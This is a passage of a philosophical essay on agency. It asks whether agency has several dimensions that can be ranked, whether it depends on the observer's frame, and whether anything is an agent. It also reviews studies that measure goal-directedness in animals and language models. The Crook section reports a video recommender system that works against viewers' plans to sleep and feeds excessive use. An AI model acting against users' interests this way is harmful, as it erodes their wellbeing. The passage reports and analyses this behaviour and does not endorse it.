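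Efficacy may not be a dimension of agency at all. A prisoner in chains can do almost nothing unaided, but he seems to be as much of an agent as before. Dung includes efficacy on the grounds that a being is more agentic if its behaviour can matter without support from others. That is a good reason to care about efficacy when assessing what a system might do, but a weaker reason to think that paralysis makes a person less of an agent.

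### How fast comparability falls

Suppose that two systems' levels on *n* dimensions are independent random numbers on a continuous scale. System A is ahead on any one dimension with probability 1/2, so it is ahead on all of them with probability (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. The same is true of system B. The chance that one of them dominates the other is therefore

2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

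This is 1/16 for five dimensions and 1/128 for eight. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) give the same formula for choices between options with several objectives, such as the cost and quality of a car. They also counted the options in randomly generated problems that no other option dominated. These made up fewer than 5% of the options with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

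Larger groups contain more pairs, so some pairs may be rankable even when most are not. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that, for a large number *N* of random profiles, the threshold for eliminating all rankable pairs is about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of *N* dimensions. Well above that threshold, there is almost certainly no rankable pair. For a hundred profiles, the threshold is about thirteen dimensions.

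Coarse scores make dominance more likely, because ties do not prevent it. If each of five dimensions has four equally likely levels, the chance of dominance rises from about 6% to about 19%.

Correlation between dimensions matters more, and real dimensions of agency are correlated, since animals that learn well tend to plan well too. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex*, study the probability that *n* equally correlated, normally distributed quantities are all positive. If these quantities are A's leads over B on each dimension and the correlation is 1/2, their formula gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). Each lead then behaves like a random number for that dimension minus one random number that all the dimensions share, so A is ahead everywhere exactly when the shared number is the smallest of the *n* + 1.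 B has the same chance of being ahead everywhere, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/(*n* + 1).

| Number of dimensions | Independent dimensions | Correlation of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 2/9 |

The value of 1/2 is only an example. Negative correlations have the opposite effect and make dominance even rarer than independence does.

### Crook's eight dimensions

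In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook collected properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers associate with agency. He merged overlapping properties and looked for the smallest set that would capture most of the variation. He then used the resulting eight dimensions to describe a recommender system trained to maximise the time people spend watching videos on a platform like YouTube.

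| Dimension | Meaning | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about certain states in varied contexts | High |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that cooperate | High |
| Learning | Changing behaviour with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Adapting behaviour to context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without an outside prompt | Low to moderate |
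| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on goals, preferences and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Having a body within an environment | Very low |

The recommender system selects videos without supervision, but only when a user visits the platform, so Crook gives it a low to moderate score for autonomy. He also compares it with a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot in a chart of rough estimates. On plausible scores, neither the recommender nor the bacterium ranks higher on every dimension, since the recommender learns far more while the bacterium has a body and moves on its own.

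Crook is interested in the mix of features in a system's profile rather than in how the profile ranks. He argues that people recognise agents mainly by embodiment, autonomy, goal-directedness and temporal coherence. How difficult an agent is to deal with also depends on other features, such as how quickly it learns and how flexibly it behaves. In animals these features usually occur together, so a runner who meets a growling dog knows to be careful. But someone watching videos may not notice that a system is working against their plan to go to bed early, and so may take no precautions.

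Crook suggests that this helps explain digital addiction, and cites a study which found that recommender systems significantly increase excessive use of video websites. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that people would suffer less harm if they recognised the system as an agent. His evidence is that people respond differently to a system when researchers describe it differently, and he calls this evidence merely suggestive.

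If he is right that AI systems separate features that used to occur together, the correlations between dimensions are weaker when the comparison includes machines. Two animals would then be easier to rank than an animal and a machine.

### What fixes the list?

Dung, Crook, and Chai and Railton choose their dimensions in different ways, and there are other lists, such as the four dimensions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The choice of dimensions affects which systems can be ranked. Crook has no dimension for efficacy, so on his list a human with locked-in syndrome would probably dominate a bacterium, unless embodiment includes the ability to move.

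Adding a dimension can never make an unrankable pair rankable, because each system is still ahead on some dimension, but it can easily undo a ranking. On Dung's list, a healthy adult human dominates a dog. Chai and Railton's list includes the capacity to detect and represent features of the environment, and dogs detect smells that no human can. If smell counts towards that capacity, the human no longer dominates the dog. Anyone who wants to rank humans above dogs needs a reason to leave smell out or to treat it as a small part of some broader capacity.

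Combining several abilities into one dimension has the opposite effect. Dung's dimension of autonomy covers both starting one's own behaviour and learning. He requires a system to start its own behaviour before learning can raise it to a high level, so a spider that learns little ranks above a program that learns a great deal but acts only when prompted. Crook separates autonomy from learning, so neither the spider nor the program ranks higher on both. Dung assumes that each of his dimensions is unified, but combining initiative with learning raises the same problem, on a smaller scale, as combining the dimensions.

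Crook drew his list from the literature, so it reflects what researchers have cared about, including any mistakes they share. He replies that his argument does not depend on the exact list, because other reasonable lists would also separate the features people use to recognise agents from those that make agents hard to deal with. This reply is convincing for his argument about risk, but it does not help rank things by how much agency they have.

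Dung justifies his dimensions of agency by their usefulness. He does not say whether an account of agency is useful because it captures what agency is, or whether usefulness is all one can ask of it. If usefulness is all that matters, people with different purposes may have good reason to use different lists of dimensions, and may then disagree about which systems can be ranked.

Chai and Railton's list has a more unified basis. They argue that their seven capacities form a "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. This explains why expectation and learning belong together, since a system learns by noticing that an outcome differs from what it expected. It also gives some reason to exclude strength, which does not help a system coordinate its behaviour. The list is still open-ended, because they say more sophisticated agency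 also involves memory of past episodes, communication and self-regulation by norms.

### Weights and totals

A weighted total would rank every pair. It is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by a weight for the importance of its dimension. With equal weights, the illustrative scores come to 12 for the human with locked-in syndrome, 10 for the dog, 6 for the chess engine and 4 for the bacterium.

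That order depends on arbitrary choices, even though it looks sensible. If efficacy counts double, the dog outscores the human 13 to 12. Agreeing on the weights would not be enough, because the scores record only the order of the levels. The highest level of efficacy could just as well be labelled 10 as 3, and with that label and equal weights, the dog scores 17 and the human still scores 12. A total is meaningful only if the gaps between levels are meaningful. Formal measures of goal-directedness might provide meaningful gaps on one dimension, but the other dimensions would need them too.

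The dimensions may not even be measurable in the same way. Planning could perhaps be measured in hours or steps ahead, whereas levels of reflection may only be ranked. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel discuss this problem for concepts such as democracy, which depends on factors such as voter turnout, civil liberties and independent courts. They resist the conclusion that there is no such thing as being more democratic overall, although an impossibility theorem might seem to show this.

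D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, compare combining dimensions with combining voters' preferences. Each dimension corresponds to a voter who prefers the system that is higher on it, and dominance resembles a unanimous vote in which some voters may abstain. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied methods that always produce a complete and consistent ranking of three or more options, whatever the voters prefer. He proved that if such a method respects unanimity and ranks any two options using only the voters' preferences between those two, then one voter's preferences always prevail. For agency, this would mean that a slight lead on one dimension, such as goal-directedness, outweighed any deficit on all the others.

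Supporters of an overall ranking can avoid this result by measuring how large each lead is, since Arrow's theorem assumes that only the order matters. They can also accept that some pairs have no ranking. People who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on limits on them. If one treats the illustrative scores as real quantities, any weighting that gives efficacy less than half the total puts the human with locked-in syndrome above the bacterium. That limit doesn't settle how the human and the dog rank, because the human is ahead with equal weights, but the dog is ahead if efficacy gets 40% and the other dimensions get 15% each.

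This compromise seems reasonable because it gives the verdict nearly everyone expects about the bacterium without implying there is a precise answer about the dog. But someone has to justify the limits, and the justification may depend on the purpose of the comparison. A factory inspector who wants to know which robot could cause an accident has reason to weight efficacy heavily. Someone deciding who should be held responsible for a choice would probably care more about intentionality.

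### Does a profile make the word redundant?

A critic could accept all five of Dung's dimensions and still see no need for the word "agency". If we have already described a system as starting its own behaviour, planning months ahead and being unable to act without human help, the critic thinks the word adds no information.

Dung holds that agency has its own role in explanation because it does not coincide with other important properties. On his account, bacteria are agents, although they do not seem to be intelligent or sentient. Some philosophers think that all living things have cognition, but people do not usually think of cognition as coming in degrees, and Dung knows of no account on which degrees of cognition match his dimensions of agency. He concludes that agency does not reduce to any of these properties and that its usefulness does not depend on its connection with them.

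This is a reply to someone who wants to replace "agency" with "intelligence", but not to a critic who wants to replace it with a score on each of the five dimensions, since those scores describe exactly what Dung means by agency. To answer that critic, Dung needs a reason to treat the five dimensions as a group. Chai and Railton's idea of a functional kind could provide one. If capacities have effects together that they do not have separately, a word for the combination helps people look for those effects and expect them in new cases.

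Words like "health" work similarly. Michels (2025), in *Multidimensional Properties*, makes a partial case that properties such as health, beauty and virtue are not a special kind of property and that philosophers can explain them in more familiar terms. Even if he is right, a doctor with all of a patient's test results can still usefully ask whether the patient is healthy, because the answer affects what to do next. "Agency" would be useful in the same way if a system's overall profile affected what people should expect from it or how they should treat it.

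The word "agent" is easier to replace. By Dung's truth condition, a thing is an agent if and only if it is minimally goal-directed, so "minimally goal-directed" could replace "an agent" in any sentence that only says whether something is an agent.

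## Is agency in the thing itself or in how it is described?

Dung's test for whether a thing has a goal depends on whether attributing one to it is useful to people. Dennett, whose idea the test is based on, thought that people attribute the goals, but that the facts that make this useful do not depend on people. If so, bacteria could still be agents even if nobody found it useful to attribute goals to them, though Dung's test may seem to imply otherwise.

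### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance uses the assumption that it will work as its designer intended, as when people set an alarm clock. The intentional stance uses its supposed beliefs and goals, as when a chess player expects her opponent to move a threatened queen, which she could never predict from the particles in his body.

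In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett answered the objection that goals attributed for convenience are only useful fictions with an account of what a pattern is. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Describing it exactly by listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a much shorter description is enough. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

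Patterns can also be more or less noisy. Suppose that someone reverses a proportion *p* of the dots at random. An exact description must now mention the bars and then list the exceptions, which takes at least about

900 × [−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)] bits.

This is 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10% are wrong and 730 if 25% are wrong. At 50% it is the full 900, so mentioning the bars saves no bits.

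Dennett thinks beliefs and goals are like the bars because they give a short, slightly inaccurate description of what someone does. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he places an order, but they might not notice that he could have placed the same order in many other ways, with the same effect on the market. They would then have missed a real pattern, even though they didn't need it for their prediction.

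This view makes agency a matter of degree, because there can be more or less to gain from treating something as an agent. The gain is larger if the predictions are more accurate, if they cover more situations, or if every other description is much longer. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adapts three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics already predicts the whole path. For a thermostat, "start heating if the temperature is below the set point" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a far shorter description.

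But how much we gain by treating something as an agent depends on which other descriptions are available. If biologists found a simple rule that predicted everything an insect does, they would gain less by treating it as an agent, although the insect would not have changed. Dennett can reply that the comparison should be with the best description that exists, not the best one anyone knows. In that case, nobody can be sure how much of an agent the insect is, because someone may yet find a shorter description.

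### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis directly states how a system responds to its inputs. An "agent" hypothesis gives the system a goal and says that it mostly does what is best for achieving it. An observer who starts with equal confidence in both can use Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

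For example, suppose a beetle comes to a fork ten times, with food on one side each time, and goes to the food nine times. If it is an agent that wants food and chooses correctly 90% of the time, this exact sequence has a probability of 0.9<sup>9</sup> × 0.1, or about 0.039. If it is a device that turns at random, the probability is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the beetle is an agent is now 0.039/0.040, or about 97.5%.

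The result changes if the observer considers a better device hypothesis, in which the beetle turns towards the stronger smell with one mistake in ten. This hypothesis also gives the observations a probability of 0.039, so the observer is back at 50%. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues applied the method to an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent was defined as something that wanted to reach one of the balloons, and a device as something that chose each move using only its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. The table shows how well each kind of hypothesis predicted five paths. Scores are negative natural log probabilities, so lower is better.

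| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Changes target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

For the object that goes straight to a balloon, the difference in scores corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. For the one that takes a detour, the odds are almost 100,000 to 1. These odds measure how confident an observer should be that agent hypotheses explain the behaviour better. A longer path can provide more evidence, so the odds can be higher for the clumsier object, though it is surely not a hundred times more of an agent.

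Orseau and colleagues calculated the score of 30.3 in the last row on the assumption that agents can change their goals. When they considered only agents with one fixed goal, the score rose to 92.1, which made the device the better explanation. So whether an agent or a device better explains the same path depends on what kinds of agents the observer considers. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about the many approaches that model agents from the outside.

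The observer's computing power matters too. A device description can include a general program for working out the best way to reach any goal, so it never needs to exceed the length of the agent description by more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time the calculations take, since this matters to any real observer, though it would not matter to Dennett's Martians.

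### What would it do if things were different?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

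Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while heading left gives it a chance of only 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, heading left becomes the better choice. If the mouse switches to heading left after enough trials to learn about the change, that is evidence that it is an agent.

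A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Most reinforcement learning systems also fail the test once training is over, although the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

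*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) later adopted this yes-or-no definition under the name "functional agency". To measure degrees instead, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. They compare two models of a system's choices. In the first, the system chooses at random. In the second, it pursues a particular goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The system's "maximum entropy goal-directedness" is how much better the second model predicts its choices when the level of competence in that model is set to fit them best.

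For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the second model's average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two options scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between these scores, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went towards the cheese and 0 if it moved at random.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score rises with the number of options, from 0.69 for two to ln 4, or about 1.39, for four. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, the score for perfect behaviour fell as they enlarged the target area, because a larger target is easier to reach by chance. They therefore describe the score as a measure of evidence, so a low score does not necessarily mean a system lacks goals.

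The score also depends heavily on which variables researchers choose to measure. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would therefore not be very informative. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something that nobody thought to measure.

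### Tests on language models

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

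Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The simulated blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Besides the two-block tower, three tasks involved arranging all the blocks into two towers of similar height. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by giving it the parts of each task separately, then used 10,000 simulations to calculate how well it could have done overall.

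Most models were not fully goal-directed. All of them took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models themselves.

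All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which could conflict with taking many careful measurements. A low score might then mean that a model is pursuing two goals at once.

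Researchers can look for evidence of goals inside a system as well as in its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. They also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, the goal location it predicted was less than two squares off on average.

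On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map, and that its goal is more than a convenient summary of its behaviour.

The evidence is not conclusive. Overall, fewer of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map (82.5%) than on the real one (about 87%). With only four possible moves, some of the matches may be coincidences. In preliminary experiments, changing the internal activity affected the model's choices only when the researchers changed it in every layer of the network at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe found.

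Arghal and colleagues also put a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. One observer might call this a distraction, and another a weak second goal of collecting keys. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such problems are unavoidable and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Behavioural tests depend on what researchers assume about goals and agents, and probes depend on how researchers interpret the system's internal states.

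### Levels of abstraction and reference frames

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, defines something as an agent only at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer takes into account. At that level, it must interact with its environment and be able to change its state without an outside prompt and change the rules by which it operates in response to experience.

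One of their examples is MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, then adds or removes beads depending on who wins. Someone who sees only the moves over a long series of games finds that the machine's way of playing changes, so it counts as adaptable. Someone who also sees the beads and the instructions for adding them finds a procedure that never changes.

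A critic could reply that the same argument would apply to people. If neuroscientists knew all the rules by which connections in the brain change, they could describe learning as a fixed procedure too. That description would seem to explain how people adapt, and it would be odd to conclude from it that people do not adapt at that level of description.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that whether a system has each of four properties of agents depends on a choice by the observer. The properties are based largely on the enactivist conditions, and the four choices together make up a "reference frame".

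An observer must first decide where the system ends. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, researchers can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. Different boundaries may pick out different things, in which case it is no surprise that one is an agent and another is not. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument does not rest on boundaries alone.

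An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird meets this condition when it flaps its wings, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' test, whose results depend on which variables researchers include in their model. For example, some learning programs consist of an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. However, not all such differences show that agency is relative. Kenton and colleagues explain that if researchers leave out a real decision, the test may label its effects as decisions instead, which looks like a mistake in the model.

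The argument about goals is stronger. Abel and colleagues point out that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem also arises mathematically, because if every outcome is worth nothing, all actions are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Observers therefore need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

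But observers can't attribute whatever goals they like. Suppose someone says that a working thermostat and the broken one both aim for whatever temperature the householder chooses. They would predict that both will bring the room to 23 °C when the householder turns the dial to 23 °C, and they would be wrong about the broken one.

Finally, an agent adapts what it does to its circumstances. In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation is adaptive if we consider its actions, which vary with the situation, but not if we consider the rule, which never changes. This relativity seems harmless. Leeds is north of London but south of Edinburgh, and people can agree on both once they say which city they are comparing it with.

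Abel and colleagues conclude that the agency of any system depends on the frame, but their premises are weaker than that. They say that the source of action depends on the frame in some cases, goals in nearly all cases, and adaptivity for many systems. An adult human could still be an agent in every frame that anyone has a good reason to use. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined frames formally or proved their claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could be developed into a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If such a principle is right, the choice is not arbitrary.

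### Agency as a social attribution

Whether a system has agency might depend on how a whole community treats it, as well as on the frame one person uses to describe it. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a property of an individual. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". She wanted researchers to study how different cultures understand agency instead of asking who has more of it. Some of the evidence comes from language, such as grammatical markers in Samoan that can give clues about whom speakers regard as an agent.

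Timaite and Castelle think agency emerges when people treat something as an agent, so it can vary with the observer and the social setting. They cite an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. They also borrow two dimensions of agency from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and what rights and duties they recognise.

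Timaite and Castelle applied these dimensions to six definitions of agents that AI researchers proposed in the 1990s. All six included control and the design of behaviour. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability, because it allowed for an agent that expects others to return a favour. Timaite and Castelle suggest testing current systems by asking whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. They warn that the usual view may help companies avoid blame.

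Their argument is convincing as an account of how people give and withdraw the status of an agent, but less so as an account of everything people mean by agency. Flexibility, half of their own framework, looks like something a system has whether or not anyone recognises it. A dog living alone on an island can still control its movements and hunt for food.

Even if agency were entirely a matter of attribution, it could come in degrees. Popularity depends on what other people think, but one singer can be more popular than another, and researchers can measure the difference. Ahearn's claim that agency is not a quantity therefore needs a separate argument.

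The regress that Barandiaran and colleagues raised about boundaries also threatens this view, since people who treat something as an agent must already be agents. Timaite and Castelle could say that people make each other agents by treating each other as agents, much as a banknote is money because people accept it. But people could exist and accept pieces of paper before there was money, whereas it is harder to see how they could treat each other as anything before there were agents.

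### Is relative agency still real?

Velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but nobody thinks this makes it unreal. If a passenger walks at 5 km/h towards the front of a train travelling at 100 km/h, her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither is her "true" velocity. Isaac Newton believed there was also an absolute velocity through space itself, but later physicists gave up that idea while keeping the concept of velocity.

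Agency is similar in that once people have chosen a frame, the answer no longer depends on their opinions. Everyone who uses MacDermott and colleagues' method and the same data to score the mouse on reaching the cheese will get 0.19. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to choices such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. The paper says this dependence is not an arbitrary observer effect, because it compares systems under matching choices.

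Different frames also share some facts. Observers in all steadily moving frames agree on whether the train is braking, even though they disagree about its speed. Likewise, people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can agree on what it would do if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Any good description of the thermostat has to fit that fact.

The comparison works less well for converting between frames. Adding or subtracting 100 km/h converts the passenger's velocity from one frame to the other, but there is no general rule like this for agency. Someone who knows only that MENACE is an agent at one level of abstraction can't calculate whether it is one at another.

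MacDermott and colleagues did prove a limited result that connects different choices of variables. Suppose that a system's present choices can affect the world next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. The system must then be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. In their notation, where *D* stands for the decisions, *T* for the later state and *S* for the earlier one,

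MEG<sub>*T*</sub>(*D*) ≤ MEG<sub>*S*</sub>(*D*).

This rules out some combinations of scores, but it does not allow anyone to calculate one score from the other.

Agency also differs from velocity in that some frames for agency are better than others. The laws of motion are the same in the frame of the ground and the frame of a steadily moving train, but describing a rock as trying to convince people that it is a rock does not help predict what it will do. If Dennett is right that usefulness for prediction rests on objective patterns, this difference makes agency less relative than velocity. Some things may be agents in every frame that predicts well, while a thermostat is an agent in only some of them. But if the best frame depends on what people want to know, agency depends on human interests in a way that velocity does not.

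If agency is relative to a frame, that supports eliminativism only about agency that is independent of any frame. Eliminativists who want to go further need another argument, and the history of witchcraft suggests one. Whether someone was treated as a witch depended on the community, and the treatment had real and often terrible effects. But there were no witches, because nobody had the powers that accusers attributed to them. Similarly, if people who call something an agent credit it with a power that nothing has, then nothing is an agent, even if it is useful to describe things as agents.

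## Could it turn out that nothing is an agent?

To show that nothing is an agent, someone has to say what agency requires and then show that nothing meets the requirement. Philosophers have provided material for at least four such arguments, although most of these philosophers believe that agents exist.

The conclusion that there are no agents goes much further than d'Holbach's denial of free will. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List (2022) says that free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and mental states that cause one's actions. Someone who rejects only the alternative possibilities must therefore deny free will, but can still accept agency. Derk Pereboom and Saul Smilansky deny that anyone is truly morally responsible, because they think this would require a kind of freedom that nobody has. They can still accept that people do things,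 and asking whether thieves deserve blame only makes sense if people steal.

### No beliefs or desires

Eliminative materialists think that everyday talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a false theory of how people work. Their view leads to a short argument:

1. An agent must have beliefs and desires.
2. Nothing has beliefs or desires.
3. Therefore, nothing is an agent.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Paul Churchland defended this premise in 1981 by comparing everyday psychology with alchemy. He complained that everyday psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with neuroscience.

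Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. David Lewis, for example, thought that pain is whatever plays the role of pain, which could be the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and something else in Martians. The belief that there is tea in the kitchen is whatever state registers the tea and, together with a desire for tea, sends someone to the kitchen. If neuroscientists discover how the brain does this, they will have explained what beliefs are rather than shown that beliefs don't exist.

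The outcome devaluation experiments support this reply, because they show that rats can keep track of both what an action produces and how good that outcome is. Any future theory of rats will have to include something that tracks both. Eliminativists can answer that beliefs must also be separate states with sentence-like contents, and that brains may contain no such states. The dispute is then about how closely something must match the ordinary idea of a belief to count as one.

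Someone could also accept that intentions exist but deny that they cause anything. On the standard theory, there would then be no actions. Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s seem to support this view. He asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, and found that the brain activity that typically precedes voluntary movements began about 350 milliseconds before the urge. Libet concluded that people do not consciously start their movements. But the standard theory does not require intentions to be conscious, and List points out that people could still call off the movement after the brain activity had begun. In a later model by Schurger and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, random fluctuations in brain activity determine when people move if they have no reason to choose one moment over another. In most everyday decisions, people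 do have reasons for what they choose.

Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Radical enactivists think that all agency, including human agency, can be explained without mental states that represent the world. If they are right, people could be agents even if they had no beliefs. It is hard to see how this could work for someone planning a career or reasoning about abstract ideas, but it is more plausible for a bacterium or an improvising jazz musician. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, gives the examples of pacing aimlessly and fidgeting. She thinks it is sometimes much more obvious that an animal is acting than that it has beliefs. So if there were no beliefs, the right conclusion might be that the standard conception of agency is wrong.

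### The disappearing agent

Even if people have beliefs and desires, these may seem to leave nothing for the people themselves to do. Thomas Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, wrote that there seems to be "no room for agency in a world of neural impulses", chemical reactions and muscle movements. He thought that adding sensations and feelings would not help, because they are only more things that happen. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. One can turn it into an argument that there are no agents:

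1. An agent must sometimes make things happen.
2. An action consists only of mental events causing bodily movements.
3. If so, the agent never makes anything happen.
4. Therefore, nothing is an agent.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Wallace supports it with a dilemma drawn from Christine Korsgaard and Christopher Franklin. If mental events do all the causing, a person can contribute only by being identical to those events or by adding something to them. But a person is not a set of mental events, and if she added something, the events would not be doing all the causing.

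David Velleman made a more limited complaint in his 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?* He thought that the standard theory adequately describes defective actions, such as those of an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, but leaves out the agent's participation in human action at its best. Velleman looked for a mental state that could play the agent's role, rather than adding a special kind of causation by agents (Speaks 2004, *Velleman’s self-referential theory of action*). He chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he thought people could not disown.

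Alfred Mele replied that a desire cannot be the agent, because desires do not deliberate or decide. He also thought that the addict takes part in what she does, though in a defective way, so "shrinking agent" would be a better term. This seems right, because someone who searches the house for a needle is doing something, however much she wishes she were not.

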